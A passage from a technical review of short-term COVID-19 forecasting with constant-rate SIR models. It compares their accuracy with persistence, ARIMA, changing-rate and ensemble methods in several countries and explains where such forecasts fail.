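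A single successful forecast shows that the method can work, but is little evidence of how often it does. If success means coming within 20% of the recorded number, one success in one test rules out only success rates below 5%, at the 5% significance level. Ten successes in ten independent tests would rule out rates below about 74%. Overlapping forecasts are not independent tests. The roughly 350 forecast origins in the Belgian data, for example, cover only six separate 60-day periods.

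The evidence is weaker still if a researcher tries many windows and reports only the most accurate, because a good result is then likely even when the method is usually poor. A rule fixed in advance, like the one Absil and colleagues used to find the peak, avoids this problem. Their errors were much larger when they applied the rule beyond Belgium's national data.

A forecast that assumed constant growth from 7 May 2020 would have overestimated the number infected in Nizhny Novgorod by 81% after two weeks. This one case shows that a two-week forecast can be far off when growth is slowing, even if the average error elsewhere is small.

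## Does it beat simpler rules and models whose rates change?

In one-week-ahead forecasts of weekly American case totals, the constant-rate model had an error of 17%, only slightly better than the 19% from repeating the previous week's total. Hossain and Alam tested both, along with several more flexible methods, from the same 27 starting dates in 2021. Theirs is the most direct comparison because it covers cases rather than deaths and includes a true constant-rate forecast.

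### Five methods in two countries

One alternative was ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own past without modeling how many people are susceptible or infected. Hossain and Alam applied it to the logarithm of smoothed daily cases and chose its exact form again at each forecast origin.

Another method kept the SIR equations but let β change during the forecast. It used a linear autoregression, which predicted the logarithm of each day's β as a weighted sum of the logarithms for the previous seven days, using its own predictions for days already forecast. A third method replaced the weighted sum with a group of small neural networks. The last method used the same kind of networks to forecast cases directly, without the SIR equations. The table gives each method's MAPE for smoothed daily cases, with γ fixed at 1/14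 in the SIR models.

| Method | Bangladesh, 7 days | Bangladesh, 14 days | United States, 7 days | United States, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR, constant β | 22.52% | 35.90% | 11.67% | 19.25% |
| SIR, β from linear autoregression | 10.09% | 22.33% | 9.16% | 18.13% |
| SIR, β from neural networks | 13.42% | 32.80% | 9.76% | 17.47% |
| ARIMA | 8.45% | 19.52% | 9.14% | 15.86% |
| Neural networks without SIR | 14.54% | 31.56% | 22.14% | 26.67% |

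The constant-rate forecast was the least accurate of the five in Bangladesh, where its one-week error was 2.7 times that of ARIMA. In the United States it came fourth, well ahead of the neural networks without SIR equations. Its gap with ARIMA there looks small in percentages but larger in cases. One week ahead, it missed by an average of 7,854 cases a day, compared with 4,562 for ARIMA. Absolute errors give more weight to periods with many cases, when hospitals most need a good forecast.

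Hossain and Alam compared the SIR forecasts with persistence for the total number of cases over the next seven days.

| Method | Bangladesh | United States |
|---|---|---|
| SIR, constant β | 35.90% | 17.32% |
| SIR, β from linear autoregression | 23.06% | 16.07% |
| Persistence | 34.56% | 18.91% |

Persistence, which repeats last week's total, was slightly better than the constant-rate forecast in Bangladesh and slightly worse in the United States. The difference was less than two percentage points in both countries, so reconstructing S, I and R, estimating β and running the equations forward gained almost nothing over the simpler rule.

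The figure 35.90% appears in both tables for Bangladesh, once for smoothed cases two weeks ahead and once for the weekly total. This could be a copying error, but both values are plausible. The two-week figure fits smoothly into the sequence of errors from other versions of the model that the study tested, in which the past has a lasting influence. One of these versions had a one-week error of 25.86% for smoothed cases and 39.76% for weekly totals. If the ordinary model's errors had the same ratio, its error for weekly totals would be about 34.6%, almost the same as persistence's. So even if the printed weekly figure is wrong, the constant-rate forecast probably had no real advantage in Bangladesh.

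Daily reports gave a different ranking. For these, Hossain and Alam used a seasonal version of persistence, which forecasts each day's cases from those on the same day of the previous week. In the United States, its one-week error was 28%, compared with 65% for the constant-rate forecast and 70% for ARIMA. Unlike the other two, seasonal persistence reproduces the weekly reporting pattern. In Bangladesh, its error was 41%, slightly better than the constant-rate forecast's 43% but much worse than ARIMA's 29%.

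### Could the differences be due to chance?

With only 27 forecast origins, a few unusual weeks can change how the methods rank. Hossain and Alam therefore compared the methods origin by origin, using a test that allows for similar errors at neighbouring origins, and adjusted the results for multiple comparisons.

In Bangladesh, the linear autoregression was significantly more accurate than the constant-rate forecast one week ahead (adjusted p = 0.004). A difference this large would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally accurate. In the United States, the same comparison gave only weak evidence of a difference (p = 0.084 before adjustment).

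There was no significance test of the constant-rate forecast against ARIMA or persistence. In Bangladesh, its gap to ARIMA was even larger than its gap to the linear autoregression, so the gap to ARIMA is unlikely to be due to chance. In the United States, ARIMA's lead could plausibly be due to chance. The differences from persistence are too small to rank the two methods in either country.

They mainly studied whether giving the SIR model a memory improves its forecasts. They added the memory with a fractional derivative, which generalizes the ordinary derivative so that today's rate of change depends on all earlier values. An order of 1 gives the ordinary SIR model, and a lower order gives the past more influence. Adding memory made the constant-rate forecast worse in both countries. In Bangladesh, lowering the order to 0.9 raised the error in all 12 combinations of infectious period, horizon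 and type of count, and every increase was statistically significant.

Adding memory to the linear autoregression reduced its errors in the United States. With an order of 0.30, chosen using data from 2020, it had the lowest errors of any method, 7.54% at one week and 14.62% at two. But neither its lead over ARIMA nor its improvement over the ordinary version was statistically significant.

### Why persistence was hard to beat

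When growth is slowing, persistence does well and the constant-rate forecast does badly. Suppose β is 0.10 at the forecast origin and has been falling by 2% a day, γ is 1/14, and S hardly changes. The average of the last seven estimates of β is then 8.5% higher than β on the first day of the forecast, so the forecast of new cases for that day is 8.5% too high. If β keeps falling at the same pace, the forecast is 32% too high on the seventh day. Actual new cases rise by 3% that week, so persistence is only 3% too low.

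ARIMA avoids part of this problem by starting from the latest level of cases. The form it took most often in Bangladesh, at 16 of the 27 origins, also shows how it treats growth:

growth tomorrow = φ × growth today

Here growth means the daily change in the logarithm of cases, and φ is a number estimated from the data. Setting φ to 0 gives persistence, and setting it to 1 gives constant exponential growth. Values in between make growth fade. If φ is 0.8 and cases are growing by 5% a day, ARIMA forecasts a rise of 17% after one week and 21% after two, while constant growth would give 42% and 101%. Fading growth is a sensible compromise because people often become more cautious as cases rise, and governments often respond too.

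The linear autoregression forecasts β instead, so if β has been falling steadily, it can predict a further fall. But it can also extend a temporary trend. In the American data, it overestimated cases by an average of 4.5% when the epidemic was growing, compared with 1.2% for the constant-rate forecast. The average size of its errors was still smaller.

### The assumed infectious period mattered

Hossain and Alam's comparison with ARIMA used an infectious period of 14 days, which put the constant-rate forecast at a disadvantage. They repeated the SIR forecasts with shorter periods. The next table gives the results for smoothed American cases from a check that excluded some forecast origins because of a faulty report in June 2021. The check left out one origin for the one-week forecasts and two for the two-week forecasts.

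| Infectious period | Constant β, 7 days | Constant β, 14 days | Linear autoregression, 7 days | Linear autoregression, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11.77% | 19.65% | 8.93% | 17.68% |
| 10 days | 10.11% | 17.09% | 9.14% | 18.61% |
| 7 days | 8.81% | 14.77% | 9.50% | 19.68% |

With a seven-day infectious period, the constant-rate forecast was more accurate than the linear autoregression. Its errors were slightly below ARIMA's 9.14% and 15.86%, although ARIMA's figures cover all 27 origins, so the comparison is inexact. The poor American result therefore came partly from the choice of γ.

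A likely reason is that the reconstructed number infected, I, is a weighted sum of past cases, and a shorter infectious period gives recent cases more weight. The model then adjusts faster when growth changes. In the example with β falling by 2% a day, reconstructing I from the same cases with a seven-day period reduces the overestimate on the seventh day from 32% to 24%.

Seven days is the best value only in hindsight, so it may not be the right choice elsewhere. A fair test would choose γ using earlier data, as Hossain and Alam did with the amount of memory. Still, a forecaster can tune γ for accuracy, and the value that forecasts best need not match the clinical infectious period.

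### A holiday that changed the ranking

In Bangladesh, ARIMA had a lower MAPE than the linear autoregression and was more accurate at 18 of the 27 origins. But the linear autoregression had a smaller average error in cases, 445 a day compared with 515 for ARIMA. That advantage came from just two origins, 22 and 29 July 2021.

Both origins came shortly after Eid al-Adha on 21 July. ARIMA extrapolated the holiday drop in reported cases and the later rebound more strongly than the SIR forecast did. At the other 25 origins, ARIMA had the smaller average error in cases as well.

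A method that responds quickly to a real change in transmission also responds to a drop in testing over a holiday, and seven-day smoothing doesn't remove a drop that lasts several days. In the SIR model, the infectious count I still includes cases from before the holiday, which dampens the response. A forecaster who knows the holiday is coming can do better than either method by ignoring the affected reports or repeating the previous week's forecast.

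### Letting the rates change

An SIR model whose rates can change every day can match past data exactly. *Epidemiological short-term Forecasting with Model Reduction of Parametric Compartmental Models* (Bakhta, Boiveau and colleagues, 2020) proves this for smooth data in which S never rises, R never falls, and the three groups add up to N. The required rates are the unaveraged daily estimates of β and γ.

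Forecasting also requires a rule for how the rates will continue. Bakhta and colleagues generate many artificial epidemics with more detailed models and convert each into a curve for β and a curve for γ. They extract a few basic shapes from these curves and find the combination that best matches the recent data. The shapes extend two weeks past the end of the data, so the same combination gives the forecast.

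Vega, Flores and Greiner (2021), in *SIMLR*, use American cases from March 2020 to May 2021 to illustrate the gap between fitting and forecasting. They first fitted one β and one γ to the whole period, then calculated each week's infections from the S, I and R recorded at its start. The calculated infections matched the data poorly, even though the rates had been fitted to the same data. Fitting new rates to each week gave an almost perfect match, but it used the cases the model was supposed to predict.

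Vega and colleagues forecast by estimating next week's β and γ from the last three weekly values. When they expect the trend to reverse because the government changed its restrictions two to four weeks earlier, they instead use persistence, forecasting the same number of new infections as in the last observed week. They report errors similar to those of leading models in Canada and the United States for forecasts of one to four weeks.

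Chen and colleagues used a daily version of this idea early in the pandemic. They calculated β and γ for each day from China's counts of infected and recovered people, then predicted each rate as a weighted sum of its last three values plus a constant. They estimated the weights by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large weights to reduce the influence of random errors.

By mid-February 2020, β had been falling rapidly for about two weeks. The model with changing rates correctly predicted, a few days in advance, that β would drop below γ on 17 February and the number infected would begin to decline. A constant-rate forecast could not have predicted this, because it would have kept β above γ. The changing-rate model's forecast of about 80,000 total cases is less impressive, since China had already recorded 80,151 by 2 March, the last day of the data used.

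Liao, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *TW-SIR*, estimated the rates from short fitting windows instead. They tried windows of 3 to 30 days and chose the one with the smallest accumulated error for each country. The best length was seven days for China and South Korea, six for Brazil and Germany, five for France, and four for Italy and Spain. They then predicted two quantities, the ratio β/γ and the difference β − γ, each from its value on the previous day, and converted them back into rates:

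γ = (β − γ) / (β/γ − 1)

The paper prints this formula with the subtraction in the denominator reversed, which would make γ negative whenever the ratio and the difference both correctly indicate growth or decline. Even the correct formula is sensitive to small errors near a peak, where the numerator and denominator are both close to zero. For example, if β/γ is 1.02, a predicted β − γ of 0.002 gives a γ of 0.1, while a prediction of 0.004 gives 0.2.

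Liao and colleagues report errors within 5% for the number infected one day ahead and show the results for Italy. They also compared their method's estimated rates with those from Chen and colleagues' method, but did not compare forecast accuracy. For France, Chen and colleagues' method gave values of β/γ from −719 to 258, and theirs gave values from 0.04 to 42. Their range is much narrower, but an infected person did not infect 42 others on average, so some estimates were still badly wrong.

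The small one-day errors in both studies are hard to interpret without a baseline. Persistence, which forecasts that tomorrow's count will equal today's, has an error below 5% on any day when the number infected changes by less than 5%. Predicting China's rapidly growing count in early February to within 3% took more skill than predicting a slow decline in Italy in June. One-day forecasts can also follow a second wave closely without anticipating it, because the forecaster enters the actual count each day before forecasting the next. Liao and colleagues cite this kind of agreement as evidence that their model predicted Italy's second wave, but it mostly shows that the model followed the wave as new counts were entered.

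Researchers can also forecast β from other data. *A hypothesis-free bridging of disease dynamics and non-pharmaceutical policies* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used machine learning to predict it from records of government restrictions. Its forecasts of daily American cases up to 35 days ahead had an average error of 27%. Hossain and Alam tested shorter horizons and a different period, so the percentages don't show which method is better. But restrictions contain information about future transmission that case counts do not, especially when a government announces a change in advance.

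### Three weeks ahead in Texas

A simpler way to allow for changing transmission is to forecast a few scenarios. Zhao, Merchant and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19*, estimated the effective reproduction number from recent cases in Texas and made three forecasts, with that number unchanged, 5% higher and 5% lower.

They used a renewal model, which calculates new cases directly from earlier ones:

C_t = R_e × (w₁C_(t−1) + w₂C_(t−2) + …)

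R_e is the effective reproduction number, and the weights w describe how long it takes one case to lead to the next. The SIR model can take the same form because I is a weighted sum of past cases. When S is nearly constant, its weights are w_k = γ(1 − γ)^(k−1). Zhao and colleagues used different weights, with a mean of 3.95 days, but holding R_e fixed is almost the same assumption as holding β and γ fixed.

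They made three-week forecasts from four dates in 2020 and compared the curves with reported cases.

| Forecast origin | Closest forecast for Texas | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | R_e unchanged | A stay-at-home order was in force |
| 15 June | Between unchanged and 5% higher | Businesses were reopening |
| 15 August | 5% lower | The state had introduced a mask mandate in July |
| 15 October | 5% higher | A new wave was beginning |

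The constant forecast was clearly the best only in April. Zhao and colleagues don't report numerical errors, but the effect of a 5% change in the reproduction number gives a rough idea of their size. With SIR weights that have the same mean delay, and steady cases at the start, a 5% higher reproduction number produces about 35% more daily cases after three weeks, and a 5% lower one produces about 26% fewer. The constant forecast was therefore probably about a third too high by the end of the August test and a quarter too low in October. As with Moein and colleagues' scenarios, a forecaster can't tell in advance which of the three curves will be closest.

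The forecasts were less successful in the Brazos Valley, a group of seven Texas counties that includes Texas A&M University. Zhao and colleagues used a 12-day fitting window there because the region had few cases. The August forecast missed a rise at the end of the month, when thousands of students arrived. In October, recent cases suggested growth, but the actual numbers stayed near the bottom of the forecast range.

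### Evidence from forecasts of deaths

The largest comparisons with simple rules concern deaths, which are easier to forecast a week ahead because most people who will die within the week already have the disease. *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends* (Bhatia, Parag and colleagues) puts the delay from infection to death at about 19 days. A sudden change in transmission therefore affects reported cases well before it affects deaths, so constant rates are a safer assumption for deaths over short horizons.

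Bhatia and colleagues evaluated weekly forecasts for 81 countries between March and November 2020. They combined three simple models, two of which assumed that transmission would stay constant for the coming week. Their baseline was the average number of daily deaths over the previous ten days.

| Phase of the epidemic | Share of weeks in which the models beat the baseline |
|---|---|
| Definitely growing | 74.4% |
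| Definitely decreasing | 76.8% |
| Likely growing | 30.7% |
| Indeterminate | 24.7% |

The models usually beat an assumption of no change when there was a clear trend, but usually did worse when there wasn't. This is strong evidence that estimating a growth rate is worthwhile once the data show it is well above or below zero. Otherwise, the estimate may be mostly noise, and assuming no change is safer.

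The baseline, a ten-day average, was somewhat easy to beat during strong growth because it lags further behind than a seven-day average. If deaths grow by 5% a day, the ten-day average is about 35% too low for the following week, and the seven-day average is about 30% too low. The models also beat a straight line through the last ten values in 79.6% of clearly growing weeks and 90.8% of clearly declining ones.

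For longer forecasts, Bhatia and colleagues combined the latest estimate of the reproduction number with earlier ones, going back as long as these were statistically compatible with it. The combined estimate therefore used more data when transmission had been stable and less after it had changed. The method also allowed for a decline in the number of susceptible people. The average error still rose from 40% of the observed deaths at one week to 260% at four weeks, though a few very large errors inflated the four-week average. The error was smaller than the observed number of deaths in 91% of weeks for one-week forecasts and 66% for four-week forecasts. These errors are averaged over many simulated forecasts, so they also reflect how widely the simulations spread and aren't equivalent to the MAPE of a single forecast.

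An even simpler rule did surprisingly well against large groups of models. *On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts* (Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher, 2022) tested the Euler forecast, named after a basic method for solving differential equations. It takes the latest weekly number of deaths and adds the most recent weekly change for each week ahead, after smoothing to reduce noise. If deaths rise from 1,000 to 1,200 in a week, the rule without smoothing forecasts 1,400 for the next week and 2,000 for the fourth. Constant exponential growth would give 1,440 and about 2,490.

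They compared the SIR model with two ensemble forecasts, which combine the predictions of many research groups. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published an ensemble of more than 65 forecasts, and its European counterpart, the ECDC, launched a similar project in 2021. The table gives the sum of the absolute errors in one-week-ahead forecasts of weekly deaths.

| Comparison | Euler forecast | Latest weekly deaths unchanged | Ensemble |
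|---|---|---|---|
| United States, June 2020 to June 2021 | 49,925 | 52,660 | 52,885 |
| United States, updated to January 2022 | 93,645 | 94,108 | 84,870 |
| Europe, May 2021 to January 2022 | 28,769 | 30,353 | 30,942 |

In the first American comparison, even repeating the latest number of deaths was marginally more accurate than the ensemble. In the longer one, the ensemble did about 10% better. For Europe, the paper reports a smaller total error for the Euler forecast in its results, but a smaller one for the ensemble in its discussion. The Euler forecast was closer in only 36% of the European weeks, so if the totals in the results are right, the ensemble must have had a few large errors.

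The simple rule lost its advantage at four weeks, because one week of change is a poor guide to conditions a month later. In the first American comparison, the ensemble's total error was 35% smaller. In the updated data, the Euler forecast was closer only 16% of the time.

The CDC and ECDC ensembles came from the US and European COVID-19 Forecast Hubs, which collected forecasts from many teams. Hossain and Alam cite an evaluation in which only about two-thirds of the US hub's death-forecasting models beat a naive baseline. They also cite a European evaluation in which case forecasts became less accurate as the horizon grew. The hubs included many kinds of models, so these results don't measure the accuracy of constant-rate SIR forecasts. However, even research teams with more data and more elaborate methods commonly failed to beat a simple rule.

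### Reasons to use the SIR model anyway

Hossain and Alam argue that the SIR model has an advantage over ARIMA because it estimates epidemiologically meaningful quantities, such as the transmission rate β and the number of people infected. If an SIR forecast is wrong, a forecaster can check whether β has changed or whether the number of susceptible people is shrinking. ARIMA doesn't separate these causes. However, the estimated rates have a clear biological meaning only if the assumed infectious period and detection rate are roughly right.

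The model also needs little data. Zhao and colleagues could run theirs with a small team and publish three-week forecasts daily on a public dashboard. Bhatia and colleagues kept their forecasts going for about two years, while several other international projects stopped. They point out that models based on mobile-phone data worked early in the pandemic, but the link between movement and transmission later weakened in most countries. A model that uses only reported cases or deaths doesn't depend on that link. But persistence, ARIMA and the Euler forecast need just as little data, so this favors simple methods in general.

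The strongest argument for the SIR model is that forecasters can use it to estimate the effects of changes that haven't happened yet. For example, a health department may want to know how many cases to expect if schools reopen and contacts rise by 10%. A forecaster can represent this in the SIR model by raising β by 10% from the reopening date. ARIMA, fitted only to past cases, has no quantity that represents contacts. It forecasts what usually follows a series like the recent one, so its forecast is the same whether schools reopen or stay closed.

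Such scenarios need a good value for γ. The epidemic stops growing when β falls by a share of 1 − 1/R_e. In the earlier example with cases growing by 4.25% a day, contacts must fall by 18%, 30% or 37% to stop growth if the infectious period is 5, 10 or 14 days. The infectious period can't be determined from case counts, so a forecaster who wants to advise on restrictions must get it from clinical or contact-tracing studies.

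## In which situations do the forecasts fail?

A constant-rate forecast fails when the growth rate changes for a reason that the SIR equations leave out. With β and γ fixed, the growth rate βS/N − γ can change only through S. In the model, nobody who has caught the disease becomes susceptible again, so S and the growth rate can fall but never rise.

The constant-rate model cannot produce a second wave. Once the growth rate is negative it stays negative, and the number infected declines towards zero. Avlas, Demenchuk and Makarov (2026), in *Simplified identification of the epidemic process model*, prove that every epidemic in this model is a single wave that dies out.

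For the same reason, infections in the model can start to fall only after enough susceptible people have been infected. In the earlier example of a country of 10 million, with 95% susceptible, β = 0.15 and γ = 0.10, another 2.8 million people must catch the disease before the number infected peaks. Germany's first wave ended after about 190,000 reported cases in a country of 83 million. Even if the authorities missed nine infections out of ten, only about 2% of the population had been infected, which is too few for a shortage of susceptible people to have ended the wave.

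A forecast made before a peak overshoots if the peak occurs because people reduce their contacts. Suppose this reduction slows growth steadily from 5% a day at the forecast origin to zero two weeks later. The forecast of the number infected is then 42% too high on the day of the peak. If the growth rate keeps falling at the same pace, the forecast is four times the actual number two weeks after the peak.

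### Restrictions imposed or lifted

Germany in March 2020 is an extreme example. Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions*, fitted an SIR model in which β could change on three dates. They estimated that β fell from 0.43 to 0.25 around 6 March, to 0.15 around 15 March and to 0.09 around 23 March. The last two dates match the closure of schools and many shops on 16 March and a ban on most contacts on 23 March. Cases kept growing until the third drop, which was the first to bring β below the removal rate.

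The table shows the error of a forecast that starts on the day of each drop and keeps the previous β. The calculation treats each drop as instantaneous.

| Forecast origin | β in the forecast | Infected after 7 days, too high by a factor of | Infected after 14 days, too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0.43 | 3.5 | 20 |
| 15 March | 0.25 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 23 March | 0.15 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

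β fell by almost 80% in 17 days, and few later changes were this large. But the delay in noticing the change was typical. Dehning and colleagues found that a drop in β took almost two weeks to show up in the number of new cases, partly because of reporting delays and partly because a few days of data are not enough to establish a new trend.

A sudden restriction can also make a forecast too low. If β halves overnight from 0.41 to about 0.21 and γ is 0.12, new infections halve at once but then grow again by more than 8% a day. A forecaster who mistakes the brief fall for a lasting decline will predict far too few cases.

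When a government lifts restrictions, β rises and the forecast is too low. Sokolovsky and colleagues therefore forecast Israel's late-2020 rebound with rates from earlier months instead of the lockdown's β.

### Changes in behaviour without new rules

Forecasts can also fail when people change their behaviour without a government order. In spring 2021, Germany's third wave peaked while many forecasts still showed growth. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022), in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, write that the causes remain poorly understood. The national "emergency brake" came too late to explain the peak on its own.

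In the German data from March 2020, β first dropped about three days before the authorities cancelled large events, which suggests that people had already become more careful. But the 95% interval for the date of that drop runs from 2 to 9 March, so the cancellations could also have caused it.

*Characterizing the reproduction number of epidemics with early sub-exponential growth dynamics* (2016) models such caution using a β that declines exponentially towards a lower level. The reproduction number then falls within the first few rounds of infection, while nearly everyone is still susceptible. In the ordinary SIR model, it would hardly change at that stage.

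If people relax when infections fall, behaviour alone can produce a second wave. *Geometric Singular Perturbation Theory Analysis of an Epidemic Model* (2020) describes a simulation in which the basic reproduction number is 3 when people behave normally and 0.6 when they are careful. Being careful is worthwhile for an individual when more than 10% of the population is infected, but people react late. The share of people infected rises to about 18%, falls to 5% and rises again to 13%. These levels are much higher than in most COVID-19 waves, so the simulation illustrates only the mechanism. A constant-rate forecast would be too high just before each peak and too low just before the rebound.

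A weaker version of this feedback makes cases decline more slowly. *Awareness-driven Behavior Changes Can Shift the Shape of Epidemics Away from Peaks* (Weitz, Park and colleagues, 2020) reports that cases and deaths in many parts of the United States fell slowly after their first peak, or levelled off. A forecaster who had fitted β at the start of such a decline would have forecast too few cases.

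### Germany and Poland in autumn 2020

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* tested forecasts while both countries were tightening restrictions. The researchers registered their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, and the teams submitted forecasts in real time over the following ten weeks, so nobody could choose a favourable period or method afterwards.

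Two of the entries were close to a plain constant-rate SIR forecast, though none was exactly that. One, the study's exponential baseline, repeated the latest weekly growth rate if the last three weekly totals had steadily risen or fallen, and otherwise forecast no change. The other, EpiNow2, estimated the reproduction number from recent cases and held it fixed during the forecast. The table gives the mean absolute error in weekly cases.

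| Method | Germany, 1 week | Germany, 2 weeks | Poland, 1 week | Poland, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 18,475 | 32,690 | 28,164 | 52,890 |
| Exponential baseline | 12,016 | 36,498 | 18,311 | 55,060 |
| EpiNow2 | 11,171 | 37,338 | 11,006 | 38,906 |
| Human judgement | 12,333 | 30,329 | 13,643 | 37,395 |
| Median of the teams' forecasts | 11,534 | 37,620 | 14,196 | 39,829 |

One week ahead, the exponential baseline, which extrapolates growth, had a 35% smaller error than persistence in both Germany and Poland. Two weeks ahead, its error was 12% larger than that of persistence in Germany and 4% larger in Poland.

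In Germany, the forecasts failed mainly because they overshot in early November. In the week ending 7 November, cases rose less than almost all the models had forecast. The study notes that the government closed restaurants and restricted gatherings on 2 November, and that authorities announced stricter testing criteria the next day.

The restrictions can't explain much of that first miss, because infections usually take more than five days to appear in the reports. Overloaded laboratories, the new testing rules and earlier changes in behaviour are more likely causes. Germany's public health institute also warned that the figures for 9 to 15 November were not fully comparable with those of previous weeks.

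The timing in Poland fits the restrictions better. The government closed restaurants and some schools on 24 October, and cases peaked in the week ending 15 November. Many forecasts overshot the following week, but most were accurate again a week later.

Methods based on growth rates overshot more than others after a change in trend. The human forecasters did well at these moments, probably because they could take news into account before its effects appeared in the case counts. However, the exact ranking means little because there were only nine or ten forecasts per country and horizon. Persistence also had an advantage in Germany, where cases were roughly flat for about half the period.

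### A more transmissible variant

A new variant breaks the assumption that one β describes all infections. Suppose an old variant causes 9,000 new cases a day in a country and is declining by 3% a day, while a new one causes 1,000 and is growing by 5% a day. Total new cases are falling by 2.2% a day, and the constant-rate forecast continues that decline.

| Day | Old variant | New variant | Total | Constant-rate forecast | Forecast too low by |
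|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 7 | 7,300 | 1,420 | 8,710 | 8,570 | 2% |
| 14 | 5,910 | 2,010 | 7,930 | 7,350 | 7% |
| 30 | 3,660 | 4,480 | 8,140 | 5,170 | 37% |

The two variants' combined case count falls for three weeks before it rises, although neither variant's growth rate changes. During those weeks, the case counts show little sign of the coming wave.

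Much the same happened in Germany in early 2021, when the Alpha variant replaced the original virus. Cases declined until late February and then rebounded. Most of the models that Bracher and colleagues evaluated did not represent variants separately, and their forecasts changed only once the new trend was visible in the data. One team added Alpha to its model on 1 March, and its forecast went from the lowest of all to the highest.

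Although it missed this turn, the exponential baseline had a lower mean error than persistence in Germany from January to April 2021. One week ahead, its mean error was 8,823 weekly cases, compared with 12,756 for persistence. Two weeks ahead, it was 22,858, compared with 23,785. Restrictions were fairly stable in this period and cases moved in the same direction for weeks at a time, which suits a constant-rate forecast.

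### Local outbreaks in one national curve

The table above also applies to two regions with different growth rates. The SIR model treats the country as one evenly mixed population, but the fastest-growing outbreaks make up a larger share of the total each week. If every region keeps its own growth rate, a national forecast with a single rate is always too low.

A model in the German comparison avoided this by extrapolating cases county by county and adding up the results. On 15 February 2021, it was the only one to forecast a rebound. A few states, including Thuringia and Saxony-Anhalt, had already recorded slight increases.

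But during the decline, the same model had also forecast upturns that never came, and its mean error one week ahead was 15,223 cases, larger than that of a persistence forecast. One likely reason is that random errors in the estimated local growth rates inflate the sum of the local forecasts, just as real differences in growth do. If each county's estimated daily growth rate has a random error of three percentage points, the two-week national forecast is about 9% too high on average.

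### Immunity gained and lost

Vaccination removes people from S without infecting them, so a model that ignores it forecasts too many cases. Waning immunity returns people to S, so ignoring it makes the forecast too low. Only changes after the forecast origin matter, because the fitted β already reflects earlier ones.

Both effects are usually small at first. Bracher and colleagues report that about a sixth of people in Germany and Poland had received a first dose by the end of their study in spring 2021, or roughly 0.15% of the population a day. The table assumes that β is 0.2 and that each first dose gives full protection at once, which exaggerates the effect of vaccination. For waning, it assumes half the population is immune and immunity lasts 180 days on average.

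| Change after the origin | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination protects 0.15% of the population a day | 0.7% too high | 3% too high | 14% too high |
| Immunity wanes in 0.28% of the population a day | 1.4% too low | 5% too low | 22% too low |

Moein and colleagues suggest reinfection as one reason their model missed the July 2020 wave in Isfahan, citing a study in which neutralizing antibodies lasted only 50 to 60 days. Reinfection is unlikely to have been the main cause because, by their assumptions, about 1.5% of the population had caught the disease by June. If all of these people had become susceptible again and β was 0.2, the daily growth rate would have risen by only 0.3 percentage points. Their other suggestions, large gatherings and travel from neighbouring regions, are more plausible.

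A population can lose immunity much faster when a variant evades it. Omicron infected many people whom vaccination or an earlier infection had protected against previous variants, so the number of susceptible people in effect rose sharply within weeks. It also spread while health services were struggling to report cases on time. *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data* found that forecasts were notably worse in the Omicron wave than between June 2020 and November 2021.

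### Rapid growth and decline in the United States

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated 9.7 million forecasts for the country, its states and its counties, one to four weeks ahead. The researchers used the estimated reproduction number to divide each state's epidemic into rising, peak, falling and low phases. Most teams' forecasts were worst in the rising phase and second worst in the falling phase. Forecasts were generally too low when cases were rising and too high when cases were falling.

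Only three of the 26 models included a change in behaviour during the forecast period. The rest, like a constant-coefficient SIR model, assumed that behaviour would stay the same. The models differed widely in other ways, so their results can't be used to determine the error of an SIR forecast.

The American underestimates and the German overshoot both occur because growth speeds up or slows down after the forecast is made. Forecasts are too low at the start of a wave, when growth is speeding up, and too high near the peak, when growth is slowing down even though cases are still rising. The American teams, too, forecast an increase most often for weeks that turned out to be peaks.

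Eleven of 22 teams beat persistence for national cases, but only seven beat it for the states. These scores depend on the forecast intervals as well as the central forecasts. Persistence always predicts no change, so its central forecast was bound to be wrong in the rising and falling phases. It beat most teams in those phases only because its intervals were wider.

The intervals were too narrow in every major growth phase and failed worst at the start of the Omicron wave in December 2021, when the observed values for most locations fell outside the combined forecast's 95% intervals at every horizon. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts that month.

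### Why a poor fit to a whole wave doesn't rule out a good short forecast

Avlas and colleagues found that no choice of constant rates could reproduce the first waves in Germany and Italy. They showed that in an SIR wave, more than half of the people who will ever catch the disease have caught it by the time the number infected peaks. In Germany, at most 79,698 of 190,119 cases (42%) had occurred by the peak, and in Italy at most 80,589 of 238,540 (34%).

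The date of the peak was taken from daily new cases, but the condition applies to the number infected, which peaks later. When new infections peak, a wave that follows the SIR model exactly can have had only about 45% of its cases. Both countries still fail this weaker test, though Germany fails only narrowly.

The paper also describes these two waves as especially suitable for the model because they had no significant outside influences. That is clearly wrong, since both countries imposed lockdowns. The large drop in β that Dehning and colleagues found is the most obvious explanation for the poor fit.

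Germany's wave did not follow a single SIR curve, but its next week could still be predicted, because a one-week forecast requires the rates to stay the same for only a week, while a fit to the whole wave requires this for more than four months. On the smooth curve that Avlas and colleagues fitted to Germany's total cases, new cases fell by 25%, from 10,350 in the week to 3 May 2020 to 7,790 in the week to 10 May. Another fall of 25% gives a forecast of 5,870 for the next week, 2% below the curve's 6,000. A persistence forecast of 7,790 would be 30% too high. Real reports are noisier than a smooth curve, so actual errors would be larger.

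### Intensive care in Switzerland

The Swiss website icumonitoring.ch forecast how many COVID-19 patients would be in intensive care three and seven days later. *A case study of short-term forecasting during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Petermann, Fröhlich and Wyler, 2021) checked the site's forecasts for the canton of Zürich from 1 November to 23 December 2020. Two of the site's models, CZ and BT, were extended SEIR models, and a third, MG, extrapolated past data statistically.

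| Forecast | Mean error, 3 days | Mean error, 7 days | Results inside the 95% interval, 3 days | Results inside the 95% interval, 7 days |
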